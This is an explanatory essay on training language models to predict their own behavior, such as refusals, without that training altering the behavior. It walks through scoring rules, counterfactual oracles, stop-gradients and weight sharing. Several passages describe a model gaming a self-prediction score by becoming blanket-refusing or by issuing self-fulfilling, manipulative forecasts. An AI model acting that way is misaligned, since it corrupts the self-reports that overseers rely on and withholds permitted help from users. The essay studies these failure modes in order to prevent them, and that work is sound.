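# Training language models to predict their own behavior without changing that behavior

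## How a self-prediction score can change behavior

A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, given the text so far, and writes by drawing from those probabilities. In self-prediction, the model predicts how it would respond to a given input without seeing its response. For example, it might be given a request about the chemistry of explosives and asked whether it would refuse. To check the answer, an experimenter gives the model the same request in a fresh conversation and sees whether it refuses. The model's behavior is what it outputs when given a task directly. A self-report is any statement it makes about that behavior, whether a prediction, a rule it claims to follow or a level of confidence.

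Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, ran this check on four models with 300 requests ranging from plainly safe to plainly harmful. The models' predictions were right between 80.0% (Llama 3.1 405B) and 95.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of the time. Easy cases account for much of that accuracy. On requests that a model refused in some trials and answered in others, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%.

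Self-prediction would be useful mainly in situations that developers can't easily stage. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, note that tests cover a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may encounter, and that long interactions with tools or several parties are hard to build and measure. Auditors can also use self-reports to find behavior that nobody thought to test for. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), an automated investigator identified the hidden behaviors of test models more often with trained self-reports than with any other auditing tool in the comparison. Gondil suggests sending a request to a human reviewer whenever the model is unsure whether it will refuse. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence, which it did in 85% of cases, its predictions were right 98.3% of the time.

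Without special training, models are poor at reporting their broader tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar asked twelve model configurations how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer under pushback, and compared the replies with measured rates on nine evaluations. The average correlation was 0.04. Showing the models the exact test items raised it to 0.24, but answers about "capable AI agents in general" correlated just as well with the measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar observe that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. The obvious remedy is to add such a reward, but this can also change the behavior the model is learning to predict.

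### From a score to a change in the weights

A model's weights are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine its policy, which is the probability π(y | x) of each response y to each prompt x. Training reduces a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. The gradient of the loss is how fast the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and each training step moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

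Two training methods matter here, and both belong to what Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as post-training, the stages that make a language model more useful for later tasks. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a prompt with a reference answer and raises the probability of that answer. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers, attaches a reward to each, and adjusts the weights so that high-reward answers become more likely. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets out the two update directions, which look much alike:

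- supervised fine-tuning: ∇ log π(y* | x), where y* is the reference answer
- reinforcement learning: r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x), where the model itself has produced y and r is its reward

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning weights each generated response, y, by its reward. The formula is the same for any kind of text, so the update changes how the model predicts when y is a prediction and how often it refuses when y is a refusal.

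*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) used the supervised method. The researchers recorded a model's responses to a set of prompts, then fine-tuned it to match that record when answering hypothetical questions, such as whether its answer would have been an even number. They asked about a property of the response because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the hypothetical framing and just answer the prompt. The snapshot is the saved copy of the model whose recorded behavior supplies the correct answers. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) used reinforcement learning. Its models wrote predictions, for instance about whether an edit to a prompt would flip their answer. They earned one point if the prediction matched the record and half a point for the right format.

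When the prediction is a probability, the usual score is a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Squared error (the Brier score) is the standard example. This guarantee assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the predicted event, an assumption that *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who stated it explicitly. A model that predicts itself directly violates this assumption, because the event is its own next action.

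### A perfect prediction with an error of 0.24

Suppose a model refuses a certain request with probability p and, when asked, gives q as the probability that it will refuse. The squared error is (1 − q)² if it refuses and q² if it complies. The expected error is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

(Both sides multiply out to p − 2pq + q².) The term (q − p)² concerns self-knowledge, since it measures how far the prediction is from the true probability. The term p(1 − p) is the variance of the behavior, and no prediction can reduce it because it doesn't contain q. This is also the simplest explanation of why Gondil's models did worse on requests they refused only some of the time.

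When p = q = 0.6, the prediction is exactly right, so the self-knowledge term is zero, but the error is still 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The gradient in q is 2(q − p) = 0, because the prediction can't get any better. The gradient in p is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q = −0.2. Raising p lowers the error, so training that can change p will raise it.

The same effect appears in single samples. With q at 0.6, each refusal gives an error of 0.16 and each compliance gives an error of 0.36. A reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses only these errors will make refusals more common, although nobody asked for more refusals. With a step size of 0.1, the first update raises p to 0.62 and leaves q unchanged. The second raises p to 0.64 and q to 0.604. The prediction is now slightly worse than it was at the start, with a gap of 0.036 where there was none, but the expected error has dropped from 0.24 to about 0.232.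 If training continues, q follows p upward until both reach 1. The model then always refuses, always predicts that it will refuse, and has an error of zero. Its prediction already matched its refusal rate at the start, so the error fell because its behavior changed, not because it learned anything about itself.

The model's final behavior depends on where it starts. If p = q = 0.4 at the start, both fall to 0 and the model never refuses. At exactly 0.5 the two pushes balance, but any small disturbance moves the model one way or the other.

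Switching to another proper scoring rule doesn't help. Under the logarithmic score, which is also common, the gradient in p at the same starting point is about −0.41, again toward more refusal. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the general reason. Under a proper scoring rule, the expected score of an accurate prediction is a convex function of the probability, so it is highest when the probability is at one end of its range.

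A more promising fix is to score only the self-knowledge term. Boeken and colleagues show that forecasters have an incentive to be correct, even about events they influence, if the score is an unbiased estimate of the distance between the forecast and the distribution it brings about. For a yes-or-no behavior, two independent samples are enough. If y₁ and y₂ are each 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the product (q − y₁)(q − y₂) averages out to (q − p)². At p = q = 0.6, the gradient in p is now zero. This removes the reward for being predictable, but the score can still change behavior. If the model predicts 0.9 and refuses 60% of the time, raising p toward 0.9 reduces the error just as well as lowering q to 0.6.

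### Four routes from the score to behavior

In the example, p and q could vary independently. In a language model, the same weights normally produce both, and scoring the prediction can change the behavior in four ways.

1. The gradient can run through the behavior itself. This is the −0.2 of the example. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, write it out for a model that states a rule about its refusals in one conversation and responds to a request in another, while a judge assigns a score φ for how well the two agree. The update direction is φ times the sum of ∇ log π(response | request), which they call the behavior gradient, and ∇ log π(rule | question), the explanation gradient. Keeping both terms is joint training; keeping one is one-sided training. (The problem isn't peculiar to language models: when Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling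 in Neural Systems*, trained small networks to predict their own internal activations, the networks became simpler.) Two designs address this route: a stop-gradient, which treats the behavior as a constant when computing the update, and labels from a frozen snapshot, which stay the same however the weights move.

2. Prediction and behavior share weights. An update meant only for the answer to "would you refuse?" also alters the numbers that produce refusals. Here the score doesn't ask for any change in behavior, and the change that occurs is a side effect that could go in any direction. It does occur in practice. Binder and colleagues mention a small shift in their models after training on recorded behavior, and Blandfort and Pawar, who repeated that kind of training on four newer models, found that all four had moved, some much more than others. A common countermeasure is a behavior anchor,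 a penalty for departing from the snapshot's behavior, usually measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). An anchor reduces the drift without eliminating it, as Guo, Ruis and colleagues found in *Introspective Coupling* (2026). The design that goes to the root of the matter is to give the prediction weights of its own, in a separate head, adapter or model.

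3. Someone reads the prediction before the model acts. The reader may be the model, if its earlier answer is still in the conversation, or a person or program that decides what the model gets to do next. Then p depends on q. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, where readers withdraw their money according to the forecast. In their example a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would each come true. By the formula above the expected squared errors are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so a forecaster that cares about its score has a reason to avoid the middle one. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reaches a similar conclusion: proper scoring rules can reward experts for using their predictions to manipulate the world. Most self-prediction training avoids this by collecting predictions and behavior in separate conversations.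 The route would reopen if developers trained on records from a deployed system like the one Gondil proposes, in which a low-confidence prediction sends the request to a human. The design that addresses it is the counterfactual oracle, a predictor that earns a score only on occasions when nobody who could act on the prediction saw it.

4. Developers or algorithms select among checkpoints or training runs by prediction score. No gradient has to touch the behavior for this to work. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a minimal test for it. A learner has to predict two random numbers that average zero, so the right answer is always zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses its randomness on the next step and becomes trivial to predict. Ordinary gradient descent ignored the opportunity, because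 each update considers only the current error. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst-scoring fifth of a group of learners with copies from the best-scoring fifth, the learners often took it. A developer who trains several models with the behavior gradient carefully blocked, and then keeps the one that predicts its own current behavior best, is running a slow version of the same procedure. Scoring all candidates against the labels of one frozen snapshot takes away the advantage, since a candidate then gains nothing by having become more predictable.

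### What a rising score can mean

It isn't obvious that developers should mind these changes. A model whose refusals follow a simple rule is easier to oversee than one that refuses 60% of the time for no visible reason. Krueger and colleagues stress that a shift caused by a predictor need not be bad, as when a collision warning prevents the collision it predicted. Premakumar and colleagues argue that cooperation often depends on the parties being able to predict one another. Sometimes the aim is to change the behavior. When Pres and colleagues updated only the responses, so that a model would follow its stated rules, the success rate of attacks using a standard set of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%.

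A self-prediction score doesn't measure whether the predicted behavior is good. Pres and colleagues note that a model that claims to refuse everything, and does, is perfectly consistent, so they had to add a separate reward to discourage that outcome. They also warn that this kind of training may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

The measurement problem remains even if the new behavior is an improvement. In the worked example, the error fell from 0.24 to zero although the model's self-knowledge did not improve, and someone who saw only the score would have reported a success. Zeng and colleagues describe a related problem. If a model's answers flip under only 5% of prompt edits, it can score 0.95 by always predicting "no flip". They therefore report how far a model beats a dummy predictor that knows only the overall pattern of the model's behavior. This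 comparison can detect a model that has come to do the same thing everywhere, but not one that has adopted a crude rule, such as refusing every request that contains the word "bomb". Such a model's behavior still varies from prompt to prompt, yet anyone who knows the rule can predict it.

Researchers have tried stricter checks, with mixed results. Binder and colleagues chose test prompts on which the model's behavior was about equally varied before and after training, and the gains in self-prediction held up. Blandfort and Pawar compared the gain with that of an outside predictor, which used the average behavior of other models and no information from the model itself. On a test of demographic bias, a Llama model fine-tuned following Binder and colleagues got better at describing itself, but the outside predictor improved by essentially the same amount because fine-tuning had made the model's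 behavior more like that of other models.

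## Theory: scoring only predictions that no one has read

When people act on a prediction, the prediction with the best score can be inaccurate. In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, three forecasts would be accurate once announced, but none of them has the best score. If the AI announces that a run is certain, the example's formula puts the actual chance at 94.6%, so the expected squared error is 0.054. An accurate forecast of 90% has a larger expected error, 0.09. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, an intermediate forecast that is still accurate after readers have reacted almost never has the best expected score.

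A trained predictor might not exploit this, since training rarely computes a gradient through readers' reactions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways it still could. A model might search among candidate answers for the one with the highest expected score. Or it might learn from historical records, which its predictions couldn't affect, and then generalize badly to a setting where they can affect the outcome.

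### The counterfactual oracle

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that does nothing except answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose one that earns a score only when nobody has read its answer. It works like this:

1. Someone asks about a measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit. The oracle gives an answer, o, which goes into storage.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer, meaning that no person will ever see it. The probability of erasure is small.
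3. If the draw says "erase", an automatic system waits for F to become known and scores the stored answer with a proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise the oracle gets zero, its episode ends, and only then do people read the answer.

The design depends on an independence condition:

mean(F | erased, o) = mean(F | erased).

Among erased cases, the average outcome is the same whatever the oracle answered. The oracle can't gain by influencing F, so the usual guarantee of a proper scoring rule applies again, and the best answer is the mean of F when nobody reads the answer. Because the draw comes after the answer, the oracle has to answer every question this way, including those whose answers people later read.

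Stuart Armstrong has illustrated the difference with squared error. An oracle publishes a number x between −5 and 5, and the outcome then has mean f(x) and standard deviation g(x), so the expected error is (x − f(x))² + g(x)². Two numbers, −2 and 4, equal the mean outcome when published, with expected errors of 1 and 16. Publishing −2.5 makes the outcome exactly −3, for an error of only 0.25, so an oracle that minimizes expected error will choose this slightly false answer over either accurate one. If the answer is erased before anyone reads it, the outcome is the same as if x were 0, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The expected error of an answer x is then (x − 1)² + 1, so the best answer is 1, which leaves only the variance.

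### Erasure as random selection of training cases

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restates the design in ordinary machine learning terms. "Erasure" means that the current case becomes a training case. The learner keeps learning while in use, from randomly selected cases whose labels come from a process it can't influence.

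This makes the oracle look much less exotic and also simplifies it. In the original version, the oracle receives a reward of zero whenever people read its answer. The forum discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* raised the concern that a learner might treat those zeros as evidence about which answers are good. In the supervised version, the developer can skip the update for those cases.

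The random draw also provides a guarantee, which Dai takes from Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. If the decision to train on a case is made after the system answers, and the system can't predict that decision, then it can't tell training cases from the rest and has no way to answer well only on those. A predictor trained only on old records lacks this guarantee. Christiano expects the full procedure to be overkill in most practical settings, and values it mainly as a check that a robust solution exists with tolerable overhead.

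The guarantee covers what the system answers. It doesn't ensure that an answer stays accurate after someone reads it.

### When the model predicts itself

In self-prediction, F is what the model does with a request, and the prediction could affect F if the model reads it in the conversation where it handles that request. The counterfactual design therefore means asking for the prediction in one conversation, observing the behavior in another, and scoring the prediction only if it stayed out of the second. Binder and colleagues and Pres and colleagues already keep the two conversations separate, so their erasure rate is in effect 100%. This is practical because a developer can give a model the same request as often as necessary, whereas a bank's future happens only once.

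Random erasure is useful when a deployed system normally puts predictions where something can act on them. Gondil's plan to send uncertain cases to a human would do this, and so would an agent that writes down what it expects to do before it starts. In such a system, the independence condition requires that the prediction not reach the acting model through the conversation history, a memory that persists between conversations, a shared file, or a program that chooses the next prompt.

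Here is an invented example. Left alone, a model complies with a certain request 60% of the time. If it has read its own prediction "I will comply", it complies 95% of the time, and if it has read "I will refuse", 10% of the time. Treat those sentences as predictions of 100% and 0%, and suppose that compliance rises in a straight line between them, so that a model that has read the number q complies with probability 0.10 + 0.85q. The expected squared errors are:

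| Predicted chance of complying | Compliance after reading it | Error when scoring read predictions | Error when scoring unread predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% ("I will refuse") | 10% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 61% | 0.238 | 0.24 |
| 100% ("I will comply") | 95% | 0.05 | 0.40 |

In the table, scoring predictions that have been read ranks "I will comply" first, "I will refuse" second, and the honest prediction, a 60% chance of complying, last. The winner depends on how suggestible the model is. With slightly different numbers, "I will refuse" would win, even though the model complies more often than not when no prediction influences it. Scoring only unread predictions favors the 60% prediction.

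The score has to exclude every prediction that someone has read. If 5% of predictions are hidden but all predictions are scored, "I will comply" has an average error of about 0.07, while the honest answer still has an average error of 0.24.

Erasure also doesn't stop a prediction from influencing the model when the model reads it. If a developer shows the model a prediction of 60%, compliance barely moves, to 61%. If the developer rounds that prediction to "I will comply", compliance jumps to 95%, even though the predictor learned only from cases where the model didn't read the prediction. To avoid changing the model's behavior, the developer has to keep the prediction out of the conversation where the model acts, both in training and in deployment.

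### Do language models follow their own predictions?

The example assumes a very suggestible model. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the closest real test. It gave 11 models questionnaires about their intentions and then tasks that measured the corresponding behavior, either in the same conversation or in a new one. For sycophancy (here, going along with other people's answers), the correlation between stated intention and behavior was 0.47 in the same conversation and −0.07 in separate ones. For honesty, measured by how well the models handled their own confidence, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53.

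The reading route seems to explain the sycophancy result. The models' self-reports stayed fairly stable between the two conditions (a correlation of 0.59), while their behavior did not (−0.02). But removing the questionnaire removes both its questions and the model's answers, so some of the effect may come from the questions. Kocielnik and colleagues observe that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it.

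In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Marcus Armstrong (2026; not the Armstrong of the oracle paper) isolated the effect of the answer by putting "Yes" or "No" into the model's own earlier turn. The paper measured how this shifted the model's reply to a different question about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" The two versions of each conversation differed only in that word. Across 22 open-weight models and 3,600 pairs of questions, the planted answer changed later ones, sometimes toward agreement and sometimes away from it. Most of the effect depended on a single direction in each model's internal activations. Removing that direction, except at the first token, left at most 14% of the effect in the 19 instruction-tuned models, and in all but one of them it barely harmed the prediction of ordinary text. This suggests that a developer could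 leave a prediction in the conversation and reduce its influence. But in two models the procedure also shifted answers to questions asked on their own, a side effect the developer would want to avoid.

Whether a model adopts an answer seems to depend on whose answer it thinks it is. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models moral dilemmas along with a position that the model had not favored. GPT-4o came to prefer this position in 91% of trials when the prompt described it as the model's own previous answer, compared with 44% when the prompt attributed it to the user and 17% when the prompt attributed it to another AI. In a similar comparison, five newer models adopted their supposed earlier answer in only 12% to 42% of trials, while three older models did so in 80% to 100%. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) likewise found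 that models favored their initial answer, but not when the answer came from another model.

These experiments make it likely that a sentence like "I will refuse" would have some effect on how often a model refuses, but none of them inserted such a sentence and counted refusals. The increase from 10% to 95% in the example is probably too large for most current models.

People conform to predictions too, which matters when a human acts on a model's self-prediction. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants faced the same choice in five rounds and saw after each round what an AI had predicted. The AI's way of making predictions never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants adapted to it.

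### Scarce scores and leaks

With an erasure rate of 5%, 10,000 cases yield about 500 scored ones. That is enough to estimate a single compliance rate, since the standard error around 60% is about 2 percentage points. If the scored cases are spread over 50 kinds of request, each kind has only ten, and the standard error grows to about 15 points. One reply in *problems with counterfactual oracles* suggests training the predictor on ordinary records first and using the erased cases only to correct for later changes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) restricts erasure to the world model that the system uses for planning. Every real answer can then be read, but the result can only be as good as that model. In self-prediction, developers can usually avoid the shortage of scored cases by running a second conversation that never contains the prediction. The shortage remains mainly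 in long tasks with real people or real consequences, which nobody can run twice.

Leaks are harder to rule out. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because if people will read its answer, the first oracle is no longer predicting a world without predictions. Rubi and Johannes, in a forum post on oracle designs, doubt that users would follow this rule, since they want answers to all their questions and would be tempted to ask again in other words. They also describe two companies whose oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that its own forecast is hidden but that people will see the other's. The only stable outcome is a pair of self-fulfilling forecasts, which erasure was supposed to prevent.

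This problem is acute for copies of one language model, because they tend to make the same prediction. Suppose two copies write their predictions to a shared memory and each faces its own 5% draw. Both predictions are hidden in only 0.25% of cases, or 25 in 10,000. So in most of the cases that count as erased, the acting model can still read practically the same prediction from the other copy. Making one draw per question and applying it to every copy brings the number of clean cases back to 500 in 10,000. A laboratory can enforce this, but competing companies would have to coordinate. Rubi and Johannes conclude that the only complete solution is to predict a world in which no oracles can exist, which nobody knows how to train for.

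People also disagree about what training on erased cases produces. Dai concedes that the trained model may not aim only at a low error on the current case. Alex Turner objected in the comments that the score comes from a physical system, which a sufficiently capable model could tamper with. The reply was that simply comparing a stored answer with an independent label leaves little to tamper with, and that gradient descent on single cases doesn't encourage a model to sacrifice the current score for later ones. Other commenters thought that a model with longer-term aims might arise anyway, because such aims could be simpler to learn. The independence condition can't settle this, because it concerns which answers earn a high score, not how a model comes to produce them.

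### Predictions that people need to read

Sometimes a developer wants a prediction of what will happen if no one reads it, such as when an auditor asks how a model behaves in ordinary use. But if people will act on the prediction, it may be wrong by the time they do. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this by training a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody read a forecast, the company earned a fixed amount. When people read it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error went to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. For example, when people read a forecast of 6 for a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the company earned 7.8.

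*Problems with counterfactual oracles* offers one defense, that these errors should stay small because the oracle doesn't search for self-fulfilling answers. Whether they do depends on how strongly readers react. In the company experiment, the only forecast that would have come true after publication was 10.5.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that someone who reads an answer is never in the world where it went unread. An alternative is to ask for a number that remains accurate after people read it, but several numbers may qualify. In Heitzig's example, investors read an oracle's forecast of a startup's chance of success, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate once read. Whatever rule the oracle uses to pick one gives it some control over the outcome.

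Heitzig's solution is to report a set of probabilities. Let f(C) be the probability of the event if readers receive the set C. The oracle reports the smallest set for which

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

If readers act on any part C′ of the set C, the resulting probability is also in C, and every value in C arises in this way. A set with this property is called a fixed point. Enlarging C can only add to the right-hand side, so by the Knaster–Tarski theorem a smallest (or "least") fixed point exists. The rule determines the answer completely, so the oracle has no choice to make.

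The empty set is a subset of every set, and f(∅) is what happens when the oracle gives no answer, so the report always includes the unread probability. If the oracle may report only intervals, the interval often runs from the unread probability to the value that repeated announcements would settle on. This holds if higher forecasts never lower the outcome and a range never provokes a reaction outside those to the single numbers in it. In the invented example, announcing 60% leads to 61% compliance, announcing 61% leads to 61.85%, and so on up to 66.7%, so the oracle would report "60% to 67%".

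In the startup example, repeated announcements start at 40%, the probability if no one reads the forecast, and fall toward 10%, so the smallest set contains neither 80% nor 90%. Heitzig's variant includes every self-fulfilling number, but here it gives a range of 10% to 90%, which tells the founder very little. Both versions also require estimates of how readers would react to reports that the oracle never makes, and Heitzig leaves open how to learn these. Readers still react to the set, too. The proposal removes the oracle's choice among outcomes but deliberately keeps its influence, so it suits forecasts that people need more than it suits self-prediction that should not change behavior.

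One can also forecast the outcome separately for each action a reader might take. Boeken and colleagues show that this makes the problem well-posed if the prediction affects the outcome only through that action. The predictor can still give a false forecast for one action to steer the reader toward a more predictable one. Hudson proves that scoring two or more predictors against each other removes this incentive. This works for squared error because both predictors' expected errors contain the same term p(1 − p) for the randomness of the outcome, and subtracting one error from the other cancels it.

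### The weights are still free to move

Erasure was designed for questions about the outside world, where an oracle can affect the outcome only through its answer. A model that predicts itself also affects the outcome through its weights. When no one reads the prediction, the model's behavior doesn't depend on it, so the independence condition holds at every moment of training. But each training step changes the weights, and so can change the behavior.

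Erasure therefore leaves the other three routes open: the gradient through behavior, side effects through shared weights, and selection among checkpoints. In the invented example, a checkpoint that complies 95% of the time and predicts this correctly has an error of 0.0475. It will beat a checkpoint that complies 60% of the time and predicts that equally well, even if no one ever reads either one's predictions.

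Erasure can be combined with the designs that address these other routes, and one of those designs makes erasure unnecessary during training. If the correct answers come from a frozen snapshot, the behavior was recorded before the prediction was made, so no one who read the prediction could have changed the behavior.

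## Theory: what blocking the gradient does and does not prevent

Of the routes that erasure leaves open, the gradient through behavior is the most direct, and a stop-gradient closes it. Writing out the expected score shows what this removes. Let x be a request and y the model's response to it. Let x′ be a question about that request and m the model's self-report. The model produces y and m in separate conversations, so the probability of a particular pair is the product of two probabilities, and the expected score is

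J = Σ π(y | x) π(m | x′) φ(m, y),

summed over all possible pairs. Both probabilities depend on the same weights. By the product rule, the gradient of J has one term that contains ∇π(y | x) and another that contains ∇π(m | x′). Because ∇π = π ∇log π, each term is an average that an algorithm can estimate from samples:

∇J = E[φ ∇log π(y | x)] + E[φ ∇log π(m | x′)].

The left term is the behavior gradient and the right term is the self-report gradient. Pres and colleagues weight them by λ and 1 − λ, so λ = 0 trains only the self-report and λ = 1 trains only the behavior.

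When the model's outputs are sampled text, blocking the gradient means leaving the left term, φ ∇log π(y | x), out of the update. No derivative can pass through sampled text to the weights that produced it, so the score trains the response only through this term. Without it, only the term for the self-report remains, and the update treats the response as a constant. In practice, the developer excludes the response's tokens from the loss.

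Treutlein and Hudson prove in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that, under a proper scoring rule, the gradient that remains after blocking is a multiple of p − q, the difference between the predicted and actual probabilities. It is therefore zero when the prediction is accurate, as when a model refuses 60% of the time and predicts exactly that.

Supervised fine-tuning on recorded behavior has no behavior gradient to block. The responses come from the snapshot's policy, π₀, so π₀(y | x) replaces π(y | x) in the sum. Since π₀ doesn't depend on the weights being trained, the product rule gives only the self-report gradient. The same holds for reinforcement learning that scores predictions against a fixed record.

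Blocking the gradient doesn't help if the model reads its prediction before it acts. In the invented example from the previous section, "I will comply" had the lowest expected error because reading it made the model comply more often. Reinforcement learning that updates only the prediction still rewards that effect and so favors "I will comply". Supervised training on the squared error instead moves each predicted number toward the outcome that followed, and settles at 66.7%, the only prediction that is still accurate once the model has read it. Treutlein and Hudson trace this difference to what each algorithm differentiates. Supervised training differentiates the score for each outcome that occurred, while reinforcement learning differentiates the average score over outcomes that the prediction influences.

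### A leak through shared weights

Even when the model never reads its prediction and the behavior gradient is gone, training the prediction can move the behavior. Two outputs and three weights are enough to show it. Let

p = sigmoid(s + a) and q = sigmoid(s + b),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The model refuses with probability p and predicts q. The weight s affects both, a affects only the behavior, and b affects only the prediction. At the start, s = b = 0 and a = 0.405, so p = 0.6 and q = 0.5.

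Training compares q with a recorded refusal rate of 0.6, treated as a constant. The squared error has a gradient of 2(0.5 − 0.6) = −0.2 in q. Since q rises at a rate of 0.25 per unit of s or b, both weights receive a gradient of −0.05, and a receives none. With a step size of 1, s and b rise to 0.05. The prediction improves from 0.5 to 0.525, but the refusal rate p also rises, from 0.6 to 0.612. Although no gradient passes through p, it changes because it depends on s.

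More generally, a small gradient step of size η changes p by about −η ∇p · ∇L, where L is the loss on the prediction. The behavior stays the same only if the two gradients are at right angles, and nothing in the training ensures that.

Where the model ends up depends on where the correct answers come from:

| Training set-up | Final refusal rate | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the snapshot | 0.648 | 0.600 |
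| Answers from current behavior, gradient blocked | 0.692 | 0.692 |
| Answers from current behavior, gradient not blocked | approaches 1 | approaches 1 |
| Answers from the snapshot, no shared weight | 0.600 | 0.600 |

When the training answers come from the snapshot, the model learns to predict the snapshot's behavior perfectly, but its prediction is off by almost five percentage points for its current behavior. Using answers from current behavior makes the final prediction correct, but the behavior moves nearly twice as far, because every change in the prediction also changes the behavior it has to match.

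Unlike the behavior gradient, this leak doesn't favor predictability. If q had started at 0.7 instead of 0.5, training on the snapshot's answers would have lowered the refusal rate to 0.546, making the model harder to predict.

A behavior anchor can't prevent the first step of this drift. While the model still behaves like the snapshot, the penalty is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the anchor has no effect until p has moved. In this example, it could eventually bring p back to 0.6 by lowering a. In a language model, the anchor acts directly only on the prompts that the developer includes in it.

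### Training, relabeling and training again

A developer who sees that the snapshot's answers are out of date might record the model's behavior again and repeat the training. Pres and colleagues do something similar continuously, grading several candidate explanations against one reference response from the current model. They mention that a reference from the initial model would tie the training to that model instead.

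Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide the standard theory of such loops. It covers any model whose use changes the data it has to predict. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with weights θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be that model's loss on a data point z. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of solution:

- An optimal point is a choice of θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ). Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data.
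- A stable point θ* minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ*). The data stay fixed while θ varies, and the best choice is the θ* that produced them.

For the model that reads its own prediction, the optimal point is a prediction of 100% and the stable point is 66.7%. Perdomo and colleagues give a milder example with a biased coin. The likelier side has a chance of ½ + μ + εθ, where ½ + θ is its predicted chance. The stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal point is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the stable prediction is 62.5%, which matches the actual chance. The optimal prediction is 66.7%, although the actual chance is then only 63.3%. Exaggerating slightly makes the coin more predictable, which outweighs the loss of accuracy.

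In self-prediction, D(θ) consists of requests paired with the behavior of the model with weights θ. At a stable point, the model predicts its current behavior as well as its training allows, so recording that behavior and training again would change nothing. Stability guarantees nothing else, so the model's behavior may not resemble the snapshot's, and other weights might have a lower error.

Much of the literature treats stable points as a substitute for optimal ones. Chen, Chen and Li (2024), in *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents*, give a reason to search for optimal points directly: the gap between the two may be large. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) does this by adding a term to the gradient that accounts for the model's effect on the data. In self-prediction, that term is the behavior gradient. A developer who wants self-knowledge without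 rewarding predictability should therefore omit it and aim for a stable point.

Whether relabeling reaches a stable point depends on three quantities:

- ε measures how strongly the data react. Moving the weights by a distance d shifts the data distribution by at most εd (in earth mover's distance, the least average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other).
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward as the weights change. It has to be positive in every direction, a property called strong convexity.
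- β limits how fast the gradient changes when the weights or the data change.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if each round of retraining finds the exact minimum and

ε < γ/β,

the weights converge to a unique stable point. Each round shrinks the distance to it by a factor of at least γ/(εβ). If the developer refreshes the data after every gradient step instead, convergence requires a smaller ε.

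If any of the three assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their counterexamples, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. With retraining, the prediction then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable point exists. The corresponding self-predictor would reverse its behavior every time it learned to describe it.

Language models don't meet the conditions, since their loss isn't strongly convex in the weights. The loss in the example with three weights isn't either. Every choice with a = b is stable in that example, so a stable point exists for every refusal rate. Relabeling still converges in the example. If training runs to completion in each round, the refusal rate goes from 0.600 to 0.648, 0.670 and 0.681, and approaches a limit of 0.692. Each round changes s + a by half as much as the round before.

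That factor of one half comes from how the weights are shared. If the behavior depended twice as strongly on the shared weight, as in p = sigmoid(2s + a), each improvement in the prediction would move the behavior just as far, and the prediction would never catch up. The refusal rate would approach 1, as it does under joint training, even though nothing in the loss here rewards predictability.

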